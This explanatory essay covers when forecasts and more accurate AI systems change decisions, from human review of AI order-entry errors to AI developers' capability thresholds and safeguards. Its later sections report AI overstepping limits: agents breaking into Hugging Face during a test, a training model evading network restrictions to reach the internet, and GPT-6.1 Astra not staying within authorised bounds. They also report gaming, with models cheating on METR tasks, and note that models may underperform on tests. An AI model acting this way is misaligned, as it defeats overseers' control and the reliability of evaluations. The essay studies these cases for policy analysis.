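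This is evidence that the tournament influenced a decision. It doesn't show whether the funder would have launched the programme anyway, or whether the new benchmarks were worth the money. It is also an odd success for forecasting in the narrow sense, because the benefit seems to have come from learning that a popular set of measurements would not settle an argument. Slightly more accurate probabilities from the tournament would probably not have changed that.

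In another essay on the same forum, a former senior policy adviser at the UK Treasury writes that, in their experience, officials don't care whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another, and many don't know which questions to ask. A minister's staff may send back a paper that contains a bare percentage because it looks too technical. Numbers are useful mainly because they reveal disagreement that words like "likely" hide. For example, two people in the same meeting may discover that their estimates are 40 points apart. The adviser now runs the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting workshops to governments and companies, so they would benefit if funders moved money from websites and research to training.

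A better forecast changes a decision when it moves the probability across the threshold for acting. Suppose one official puts the chance of a fuel shortage at 20% and another puts it at 60%, and the government should build up stocks if the chance is above 35%. One of them is recommending the wrong policy, and finding out why they disagree could reverse the decision. Improving a forecast from 58% to 60% would not. If the threshold were 10%, both officials would want to build up stocks, and a meeting about their 40-point disagreement would be a waste of time. If the threshold were 59%, the improvement from 58% to 60% would change the decision, but the gain would be tiny because the two options would be almost equally good.

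### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Forecasts would repay the $100 million if they improved the use of $10 billion by 1%. Governments and philanthropists spend far more than $10 billion on problems that forecasters study, but nobody has shown that forecasts bring a 1% improvement. One participant in the discussion suggested estimating the improvement by finding out what share of an organisation's budget depends on decisions that use forecasts, and then how much the forecasts changed those decisions.

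Confidentiality makes outside checks harder, but not impossible. The institute already shares some details with its funders, who judge what its influence is worth. Those funders chose to make the grants, so a reviewer with no stake in them would be more convincing. The reviewer could sign a confidentiality agreement and examine a random sample of the institute's projects. If the institute chose the sample, it could present a few successes even if its work usually achieved nothing. For each project, the reviewer would compare documents from before and after the forecast to see what the client had planned and what it did.

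Changed plans alone would not show a benefit. Another critic in the discussion worried that forecasts understating the dangers of AI could have made companies' safety policies worse. In Aitken and colleagues' lower bound, changed decisions likewise count as benefits only if the forecasts are calibrated and the users understand them. The chief executive himself reports systematic errors in forecasts about AI, so the reviewer would have to check these conditions separately for those forecasts.

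A randomised trial could test the Treasury adviser's claim directly. Suppose a government department has 200 routine decisions coming up, such as whether to renew small contracts. It could assign them at random to three groups. For the first group, officials would work as usual. For the second, they would get a probability from experienced forecasters. For the third, they would write down their own probabilities and discuss the differences. If the adviser is right, officials should improve more plans in the third group than in the second. If they improve at least as many in the second, the funders of forecasting platforms have a stronger case. The trial would provide little evidence about rare decisions with enormous stakes, which both the institute and its critics care about most.

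### What to record

Most organisations can't run a trial, but any of them can keep a record of their forecasts and decisions. Before a forecast arrives, the decision-maker writes down what they plan to do and what forecast would reverse that plan. Afterwards, they add the forecast they received and what they did.

| Decision | Planned action | Forecast that would reverse it | Forecast received | Action taken |
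|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grit the roads tonight | Don't grit | Chance of ice above 12.5% | 30% | Gritted |
| Order more salt for January | Order it | Chance of a cold month below 25% | 40% | Ordered it |
| Close the hill road | Keep it open | Chance of heavy snow above 60% | 75% | Kept it open |

The first forecast changed what the council did. Gritting costs 1,000 and ice on untreated roads costs 8,000, so gritting is worthwhile when the chance of ice is above 12.5%. At a 30% chance, it saves 1,400 on average. The council can record that saving the same evening, whether or not ice forms, so one lucky or unlucky night won't distort its view of the service.

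The second forecast did not change the council's decision. That alone is no reason to cancel the service, since a forecast of 20% would have saved the price of the salt. But if no forecast over several winters comes close to the probability at which the council would change its decision, it should stop paying for them.

By its own 60% standard, the council should have closed the hill road. Perhaps the engineer on duty had no authority to close it, the councillors didn't believe the forecast, or they had set the standard without thinking about the school bus. Each of these problems has a different remedy, and a more accurate forecast would fix none of them. The log would therefore be more useful with a short note of the reason, written at the time.

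The order of the entries matters because people who write down their plan after seeing the forecast tend to remember having leaned that way all along, which makes a useful forecast look redundant. If they are asked months later whether a forecast was helpful, they may say yes out of politeness. If nobody can name a forecast that would reverse the plan, the council knows before spending any money that it shouldn't buy one for that decision.

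A log can't show what the council would have done without the forecast, because the council might have noticed the cold and gritted the roads anyway. For frequent, low-stakes decisions, the council can find out by leaving the forecast unopened on a random half of the evenings and comparing how often it departs from its plan with and without the forecast. For rare decisions, the dated plan is usually the best evidence of what would have happened otherwise. A funder could ask for the same log entries from everyone who receives a forecast it has paid for, and a client that needs confidentiality could give its entries to an independent reviewer instead of publishing them.

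## Deciding when a more accurate AI system should replace another or need less human review

An organisation should replace one AI system with a more accurate one if doing so would reduce the cost of errors on its own cases by more than the difference in price plus the cost of switching. Unlike a better forecast, a more accurate system can be useful even if it doesn't change anyone's decisions. The size of the gain depends on whether people check the system's work, so the organisation should first find out whether they do.

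### When human review pays

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI system to enter 10,000 orders a month from customers' emails. A wrong order costs $50. A clerk can review an order for $2 and catches 80% of errors in time to avoid that cost. If the system gets a share e of orders wrong, each review prevents an average loss of 0.8 × 50 × e. Review therefore pays when e is above

review cost / (catch rate × cost of an error) = 2 / (0.8 × 50) = 5%

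| System's error rate | Cost per order without review | Cost per order with review | Errors left per 1,000 orders under the cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | $6.00 | $3.20 | 24 |
| 6% | $3.00 | $2.60 | 12 |
| 4% | $2.00 | $2.40 | 40 |

When the error rate falls from 12% to 6%, the wholesaler should keep reviewing orders, but its cost per order drops from $3.20 to $2.60. At 4%, review costs more than it saves, so the wholesaler should stop reviewing orders, which brings its cost per order down to $2.00.

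After that last improvement, customers receive 40 wrong orders per thousand instead of 12. Ending the review is right only if the $50 cost of an error includes everything the wholesaler cares about, such as lost customers. If an error costs $75, the break-even rate is 3.3% and the clerks should keep reviewing the 4% system's work.

A clerk can also choose how long to look at each order. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this choice by assuming that a longer look finds more errors, with diminishing returns. A clerk who knows the AI's error rate and wants to minimise the total time spent on checking and on dealing with missed errors then lets errors through at the same rate whether the AI is wrong 30% or 3% of the time. A better AI saves her checking time but doesn't reduce the error rate of the finished work until the AI is so accurate that checking isn't worthwhile. In Lijo's example,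 an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten hours to deal with if she misses it, and she should stop checking when the AI's error rate falls below about 0.85%. Lijo has not tested the model on people.

### What a switch is worth

With review in place, moving from the 12% system to the 6% system saves the wholesaler $0.60 an order. The saving would be $3 without review (six percentage points times $50), but the clerks already catch most of the errors. If the new system costs $0.20 more per order, the wholesaler gains $4,000 a month and recovers a changeover cost of $12,000 in three months. If the new system costs $0.70 more, the wholesaler should keep the old one, even though it makes twice as many errors.

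Reviewing everything also limits how much any upgrade can save. Even a perfect system would cost the wholesaler $2 an order if clerks still checked all its work. Lijo makes a similar calculation for GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. If an expert reviews every output, review time alone limits GPT-5's speed-up to 3.6 times.

The wholesaler should take the error rates from its own orders, for example by running both systems on the same few hundred past ones.

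The work needed to replace a model varies widely between applications. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied how open-source applications moved off models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had retired. In applications that only sent prompts to a model, the median change added six lines of code. The median was 63 lines for agents that use tools, 155 for applications that search documents, and almost 700 for those built on a model that the developer had trained further. These counts exclude testing time. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists other obstacles to switching, including new access credentials and test suites that developers had tuned to the old model's behaviour.

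If the wholesaler's current model will shut down in six months, the wholesaler will have to pay for a changeover then anyway. Provided the new model won't also need replacing then, switching now only means spending the $12,000 six months early, so a much smaller gain is enough to justify it.

### Whether users switch when scores rise

Usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, moved towards higher-scoring models in 2025. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis) reports that the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by the amount of text processed, rose from 0.30 in January to 0.44 by the end of the year. Some of that rise may have come from new customers who started with newer models. Fradkin (2025) found that some releases mainly attract new users, while others take users from competing models.

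Even on OpenRouter, where changing models is easy, many customers pay more than they seem to need to. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* cites a study of usage between May and September 2025. Closed models, which only their developers can distribute, handled about 80% of the text. They cost about six times as much as open models, which performed about 90% as well. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US laboratories had only 23% of the traffic. The two figures don't cover exactly the same models, but customers' preferences clearly changed a lot within a year.

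*State of AI* (2026) reports that some customers stay with a model after newer ones appear, although most of the user groups it follows shrink quickly. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) also found older versions in use alongside newer ones, but it warns against drawing conclusions about replacement from data from a single point in time. Keeping an older model can be sensible if the improvement wouldn't justify switching.

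Kim's data cover only moves away from retired models, so they can't show how many developers had already switched for a better score. An estimated 82% of the changes came after the old model's shutdown date, only 8% went to a different provider, and 4.5% of the developers' notes mentioned an evaluation or test suite. These figures suggest that few developers who waited until they had to move compared the alternatives on their own cases.

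Individuals seem more willing than firms to use several systems. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% of 170 active users of chat assistants used at least two. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in a working paper also called *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that most firms concentrate their use on one model. None of this evidence shows whether switching benefited users enough to justify it.

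### Knowing where the errors are

Suppose the system with a 6% error rate can flag the orders it is unsure about. It flags a fifth of all orders, and 26% of those are wrong, compared with 1% of the rest. The wholesaler should review only the flagged orders, because their error rate is well above the break-even rate of 5% and the error rate for the rest is below it.

A flagged order then costs $2 for the review plus 0.2 × 0.26 × 50 = $2.60 for the errors that clerks miss, for a total of $4.60. An unflagged order costs 0.01 × 50 = $0.50. The average cost per order is 0.2 × 4.60 + 0.8 × 0.50 = $1.32, compared with $2.00 for the 4% system without flags. About 18 errors per thousand orders get through, instead of 40.

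A system that flags its likely errors can therefore be more useful than one that makes fewer errors. If the 4% system could flag its errors equally well, and its error rate were a third lower in each group, it would cost only $1.01 and be the better choice. The wholesaler needs to compare the systems with their flags included, using the best review policy for each.

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) made a similar argument about systems that advise people. It considers a person who either accepts the system's recommendation or solves the task herself. If she will redo the hard cases anyway, it may be worth giving up some accuracy on them to make the system more dependable on the cases she accepts. Training systems to maximize the team's expected result, given the person's skill and how serious mistakes are, improved that result on several real datasets.

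In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found large differences of this kind between recent language models. They tested 16 AI agents on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave an answer and its confidence. The researchers then calculated how many of the least confident answers a hospital would have to send to a clinician to get 76% of all audits right.

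GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases by itself and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet the 76% target, the hospital would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet's, a difference of 96 reviews per thousand cases. These review rates depend on how often clinicians are right on the cases they review. They also apply only to the 76% target, which seems low for medical work, and the two agents might compare differently at a higher one.

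### Setting and checking a cutoff

Many systems give a confidence score instead of a flag, so the organisation has to choose the score below which people review the work. It should start with a sample of its own cases with known correct answers. Suppose the wholesaler checks 1,000 orders and groups them by confidence score.

| Stated confidence | Orders | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 80 | 36 | 45% |
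| 70% to 85% | 120 | 16 | 13.3% |
| 85% to 95% | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Above 95% | 600 | 3 | 0.5% |

Review saves money in any group with an error rate above 5%, so the cutoff should be 85%. If the wholesaler treated the scores as accurate probabilities, it would set the cutoff at 95%, where the stated chance of error is 5%. It would then pay $400 to review the 200 orders in the third row and prevent only $200 of losses.

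Even if the average error rate above the cutoff is low, some of those orders may still be worth reviewing. With a cutoff of 70%, only 2.6% of the unreviewed orders would be wrong. But reviewing the 120 orders in the second row costs $240 and prevents losses of $640, so the wholesaler would be $400 worse off without that review.

A default cutoff can be even worse. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns every bad case a 40% chance of failure and every good case a 10% chance. A 30% cutoff would separate them perfectly, but the usual default of 50% would flag nothing. In their own tests, Husain and Saha choose the cutoff that maximises F1, which gives equal weight to the share of flagged cases that are bad and the share of bad cases that are flagged. An organisation that knows what errors and reviews cost should use its break-even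 rate instead.

Chatrath and colleagues fix the cutoff before checking it on a separate set of cases. If the cutoff fails, they don't adjust it to fit that set, because any new cutoff must be checked on unused cases.

The wholesaler could take 200 new orders that score above 85% and have someone check them all carefully. If at most four are wrong, the wholesaler can be about 95% confident that the error rate among such orders is below 5%. A system with a true error rate of 1% would pass this test about 95% of the time.

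Lijo gives a quicker test that allows no errors. The number of items to check is about 3 divided by the break-even rate, which makes 59 orders for the wholesaler and 352 drafts in Lijo's own example. This test is hard to pass, because even if only 1% of orders are wrong, the wholesaler would find at least one error among 59 orders nearly half the time.

It should also keep checking a few random orders above the cutoff. When the system changes, it should repeat the whole exercise, because the same score may mean something different in a new version.

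### Whether agents have become more reliable

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether newer agents are also more dependable. The researchers ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files, and τ-bench simulates customer service. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions and made tools fail.

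Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but the overall reliability score improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Models often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on another, and some were sensitive to harmless changes in wording.

Part of this result comes from the consistency measure. If a model succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, it scores (2p − 1)² for that task. A model that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, while a model that succeeds on three attempts out of five scores 0.04. A new model can therefore lose consistency by sometimes solving tasks that the old one never solved. Such inconsistency may be fine for someone who checks every answer, but it is a problem for a firm that acts on the answers without checking them.

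The finding about confidence matters more for selective review. Recent models' confidence matched their average success rate much better than older models' did. They had also become better at giving failures lower confidence than successes on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse. Calibration alone doesn't help with selective review, because clerks can't tell which orders to check if the system gives every order 94% confidence.

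These results come from two benchmarks, one of them cut down to 26 tasks with verified answers, and from models older than GPT-6 Astra. They still give the wholesaler good reason to make a new confidence table after an upgrade instead of assuming that the flags have improved too.

### When reviewers stop looking

The clerks' 80% catch rate may not last. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. If people reviewing AI work did the same, many organisations would be affected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their work.

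Suppose the clerks caught 80% of errors when the old system got 12% of orders wrong, but catch only 40% now that the new system gets 6% wrong. The break-even error rate doubles to 2 / (0.4 × 50) = 10%. Reviewing every order costs more with the more accurate system, an average of $3.80 per order instead of $3.20, and lets through more errors, 36 per thousand orders instead of 24.

Stopping the review would cut the cost to $3.00 an order but let through all 60 errors per thousand orders. The review therefore costs more than it saves, but that doesn't make the system safe, since its errors are as common and as costly as before. The wholesaler should try to improve the review before ending it, because restoring the catch rate to 80% would lower the cost to $2.60 an order.

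The value of flags also depends on how many errors the clerks catch. If they catch only 40% of the errors in flagged orders, the 6% system with selective review costs $2.36, while the 4% system without flags costs $2.00. The 6% system is the better choice only if clerks catch more than about 54% of those errors. They may be able to do this because one in four flagged orders is wrong, which gives them a good reason to stay alert.

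In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested how 181 professional recruiters responded to more accurate AI. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and decided which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. He built the applications from a survey that had measured people's mathematical ability, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned the recruiters to get AI recommendations that were right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, or no recommendations. He told those with AI how accurate it was and let them practise with it.

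On average, recruiters with either imperfect system did better than those with none. But those with the 75% system were more accurate than those with the 85% system, and they spent significantly longer on each application. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that also reflected the recruiters' confidence, but not on their yes/no decisions alone. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for buying a worse system than for the claim that people look less closely at a good system's work.

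Dell'Acqua also models this behaviour. In the model, a reviewer can always find the right answer by making an effort, but she does so only when she thinks the risk of a mistake justifies it. A more accurate system never makes her worse off, because she values the effort she saves at least as much as any accuracy she loses. Her employer can be worse off, however, if a mistake harms it more than it harms her. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might help. For example, the wholesaler could pay clerks a bonus for each error they find.

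More recent studies also find that people check too little or miss errors, though they don't repeat his comparison of better and worse systems. Lijo recounts an experiment in which consultants who used an AI on a task it handled badly finished faster than consultants without it, but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that users of AI agents checked less as they became more confident in them, sometimes without noticing. One participant said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), professional journalists filmed videos without correcting phrases the AI had obviously made up.

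A better display may not make human reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new design helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

Replacing the clerks with an AI reviewer may not solve the problem either, because an AI can check less when it is told errors are rare. Lijo had an AI reviewer check drafts that each contained nine figures from company filings. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per draft and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

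The wholesaler can measure its clerks' catch rate by planting errors among the orders they review. If they find 40 out of 50, the true rate is probably between 67% and 89%, which puts the break-even error rate between 4.5% and 6%. Planted errors should resemble real ones and be few enough that they don't keep the clerks unusually alert.

### Rare, severe errors

The calculations so far assume that every error costs $50. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures by AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke the rules of their customer-service tasks much less often than older ones. Severe violations were rare in their tests, but such violations can still account for most of the cost.

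Suppose the 4% system also makes a $20,000 error on one order in 5,000, perhaps by sending a truckload of fresh food to the wrong country. These errors add $4 to the average cost of an order, bringing it to $6.00 without review. Reviewing every order would cost $3.20 per order, so review is again the less expensive option, although the error rate has hardly changed. A test on 1,000 orders would have an 82% chance of containing no such error.

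Reviewing every order is still wasteful if the wholesaler can tell which ones could go that badly wrong. If review catches 80% of errors and an error would cost $20,000, a $2 review pays when the chance of an error is above one in 8,000, so clerks should check these orders however confident the system is. If only 1% of orders could cause a loss this large, reviewing all of them adds $0.02 to the average cost of an order and prevents an average of $3.20 in losses per order.

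## Deciding when test results change safeguards or release at AI developers

The wholesaler can decide how much review to buy because it knows roughly what a wrong order costs. Companies that build the most capable AI models know much less about the losses a wrong decision could cause, and most of those losses would fall on other people. For example, someone might use a model to make a weapon, or the model might break into computers by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have published policies that set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the company has to strengthen its safeguards or limit a release.

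### What the policies require

OpenAI rewrote its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that help to improve AI. OpenAI classes a model as High in one of these areas if the model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and as Critical if it could open new ones. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at either level until it has built safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

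The safeguards OpenAI requires depend on the risk area. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that a High rating in biology and chemistry requires tighter security and, before an outside release, protection against misuse. A High rating in self-improvement requires only tighter security. OpenAI had not yet specified its response to a Critical rating.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company replaced in February 2026, allowed it to deploy a model if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if Anthropic had put the stronger safeguards in place and checked that the model needed nothing more. A model could therefore need stronger safeguards without having crossed a threshold, if the tests could not show that it was far enough below.

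### Why safeguards come before proof

Suppose a developer has a model that may be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. If it can, the expected harm from releasing it without safeguards is $2 billion. Safeguards would cost $20 million, including the value of the legitimate requests they block, and would prevent half the harm. Withholding the model would cost $500 million in lost benefits and prevent all the harm. The table gives the expected cost of each option in millions of dollars.

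| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release without safeguards | Release with safeguards | Don't release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 30 | 500 |
| 10% | 200 | 120 | 500 |
| 60% | 1,200 | 620 | 500 |

Safeguards cost $20 million and prevent $1 billion of harm if the model is dangerous, so the developer should add them when the chance of danger is above 2%. Withholding the model costs $480 million more than releasing it with safeguards and prevents the remaining $1 billion of harm if the model is dangerous, so the developer should withhold it only when the chance of danger is above 48%.

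Developers often justify safeguards by saying that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability. No test gives complete certainty, so this is literally true of almost any model, and the phrase makes more sense if it means that even a small chance of danger justifies safeguards. For example, a developer who is 95% sure that a model is harmless should still add the safeguards, but should not cancel the release.

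A higher test score does not change the decision if the developer's estimate of the chance of danger stays below 2%. For example, if a model doubles its score on a hacking benchmark and the estimate rises from 0.5% to 1%, the developer should still release the model without the safeguards.

Once the safeguards are on, a further rise from 10% to 40% doesn't change the decision either, but it increases the expected harm that gets past the safeguards from $100 million to $400 million. A developer that can tighten its safeguards gradually should therefore do so between the official levels.

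Some tests can't justify removing safeguards, whatever their result. Suppose the developer thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and considers a test that detects 80% of dangerous models but raises a false alarm for 40% of harmless ones. An alarm would raise the chance to 18%, and a clear result would lower it only to 3.6%. The developer should release the model with safeguards in both cases, so the test can't change this decision. For a clear result to bring the chance below 2%, the test would have to detect at least 89% of dangerous models.

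Two of these tests together might be enough when one is not, as with the gardener's cheap sensors. If their errors were independent, two clear results would lower the chance to 1.2%. But the errors may share a cause, such as a model that deliberately underperforms whenever it recognises a test.

Anthropic ran into this difficulty with its threshold for models that can do AI research. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The effort of writing a report is small compared with the harm a serious mistake could cause, so it makes sense to write one for each such model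 instead of waiting for a test to show that it is needed.

Monitoring is more expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it covers. On that estimate, monitoring $1 million of activity costs $200,000. If monitoring would prevent 80% of the loss from a $50 million incident, it is worth the cost when that activity has more than a 0.5% chance of causing one.

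### Releases that changed because of test results

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. It could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model crossed the relevant threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not determined that the model did. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without these safeguards. The company, the policy and the date were the same for both models, so the difference in safeguards is good evidence that the assessments affected the decision.

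Anthropic had outlined plans for these safeguards in October 2024. The safeguards included stricter checks on who gets special access, software that screens requests and answers in real time, analysis of conversations afterward, and a process for quickly closing loopholes.

OpenAI used the same reasoning in February 2026 for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it launched with the safeguards for a High rating in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out. It later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating, so any gains in hacking ability did not move Sol to a new level.

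On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI based its announcement on preliminary tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. It immediately paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent.

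After further tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and announced this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. The stricter internal rules had by then been in force for more than three weeks, so the firmer finding mattered more for the release. OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber functions to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

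In November OpenAI also gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI at first gave access only to selected members of its programme for authorised security work, while opening GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it had rated High, to all members the same day. It planned to give all members GPT-6 Cyber within weeks, so the higher rating meant a short delay for those not selected.

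OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. A capability score would not explain the decision, because the company had already released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical rating. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the halt to 28 September and mentions safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. The important measurement was how the model behaved, and a more capable model that behaved better might have been safer to release.

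### Pauses that followed incidents

In July 2026, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In response, OpenAI paused its most capable models on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It later paused part of its training for two weeks and cited both the break-in and Astra's test results, so that decision can't be attributed to either one alone.

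The next pause followed an incident alone. On 20 September, a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It disconnected the models from the internet before resuming on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*.

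An incident can change a decision by showing how well the safeguards work, even if it doesn't change anyone's view of what the model can do. Suppose the developer in the example thinks there is a 40% chance that its model is dangerous, and releases it with safeguards that it expects to prevent half of the harm. An incident then reveals that they prevent only a tenth. Withholding the model is now the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above 27%, rather than 48%, so at 40% the developer should withdraw it.

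A large gain on a test may not change safeguards or release decisions. GPT-6 Astra did far better than its predecessor on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, but neither company's policy ties a safeguard to puzzle scores. The score could still lead someone to run a test whose result does require action.

### When a company changes the action

In its earlier policy, Anthropic pledged to pause if it could not provide the required safeguards. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, does not include that pledge. Under the new policy, the company would not necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The same worrying test result could therefore lead to a different action in March than in January.

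Anthropic mainly argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Its chief executive took a similar view in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

In this example, the decision depends heavily on what rivals would do. Suppose 70% of the harm that the developer could prevent would happen anyway through a rival's model. Withholding its own model then prevents at most $300 million of the remaining $1 billion in harm but costs $480 million, so the developer should never withhold it, even if the model is certainly dangerous. The same assumption weakens the case for safeguards. They would prevent $300 million of harm instead of $1 billion, so the probability of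 danger needed to justify them rises from 2% to almost 7%.

This reasoning is correct for one company if its estimate of its rivals' behaviour is right. But each company has an incentive to overestimate how much harm would happen anyway. If every company reasons this way, they may all release models they would have preferred to hold back. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception for cases where another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it.

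In his post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic can change the new policy at any time, so everything depends on trusting the company. He saw nothing in it likely to bind Anthropic in an important way. He had also doubted the value of the policy's new Risk Reports, but after the August edition he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have kept to itself. His change of mind was about disclosure, though, and publishing a risk doesn't commit the company to act on it.

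Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. It did so in November, delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei attributes the delay to a higher standard of safety, not a particular incident. The delay shows that Anthropic can still hold back without the old pledge. But outsiders could use the pledge to work out in advance what a bad test result would lead to, which they can't do when delays are discretionary.

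### Forecasting the risk with and without safeguards

A test result is easier to act on if someone has already estimated what it would mean for the risk and how much safeguards would help. The Forecasting Research Institute sought such estimates for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), asking 46 experts and 22 experienced forecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

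| Situation | Median expert's estimate, per year |
|---|---|
| At the time of the survey | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| The same result, with safeguards on AI models and on orders of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

At the minimum of 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the safeguards would save an expected 1,100 lives a year once an AI system had matched the virologists. Before that result, they could save at most 300 a year, because the risk without them would be only 0.3%. A government that considers the safeguards' cost equivalent to losing 700 lives a year should therefore introduce them only if AI matches the virologists. A government that puts the cost at 50 lives a year may not need to wait for the test, and one that puts it at 2,000 should not introduce them in either case.

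Most of the experts expected AI to reach this level only after 2030. When the institute checked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it found that OpenAI's o3 model seemed to have matched the virologists by April 2025. A government that had relied on the experts' forecast of the date would have prepared years too late. The conditional estimates were useful as soon as the result came in, because they didn't depend on when AI reached that level.

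The experts' forecasts are still guesses about an event with almost no track record. The difference between two medians also only roughly shows how much any one expert thought the safeguards would help. Making a virus takes practical skill that answering questions about laboratory problems doesn't test, so someone who thinks that skill is the main obstacle should expect a smaller rise in risk.

### When the measurement doesn't settle the question

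METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. In 2026 its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate is near the bottom of that range if cheating counts as failure, and near the top if cheating attempts that pass the task's checks count as successes.

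Whether this range matters depends on the decision. If a developer's policy required stronger safeguards at a time horizon of eight hours, both ends of the range would trigger them, and the developer would not need to settle the scoring dispute. If the threshold were 40 hours, the developer could not rule out that Sol had crossed it. The cheating also matters in deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised, and a firm should hesitate to do so if the model cheats, whatever its time horizon.

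Anthropic's threshold for AI research has a similar problem. AI crosses it by doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic clarified in April that this means overall progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Its staff have reported being about 12 times as productive with its best internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but that figure alone doesn't show that AI has crossed the threshold.

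According to the same article, METR estimates that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold, a doubling, is well inside that interval, so the scores can't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but not necessarily all of it. If AI accounted for three-quarters of the increase, it would have raised the pace to only about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

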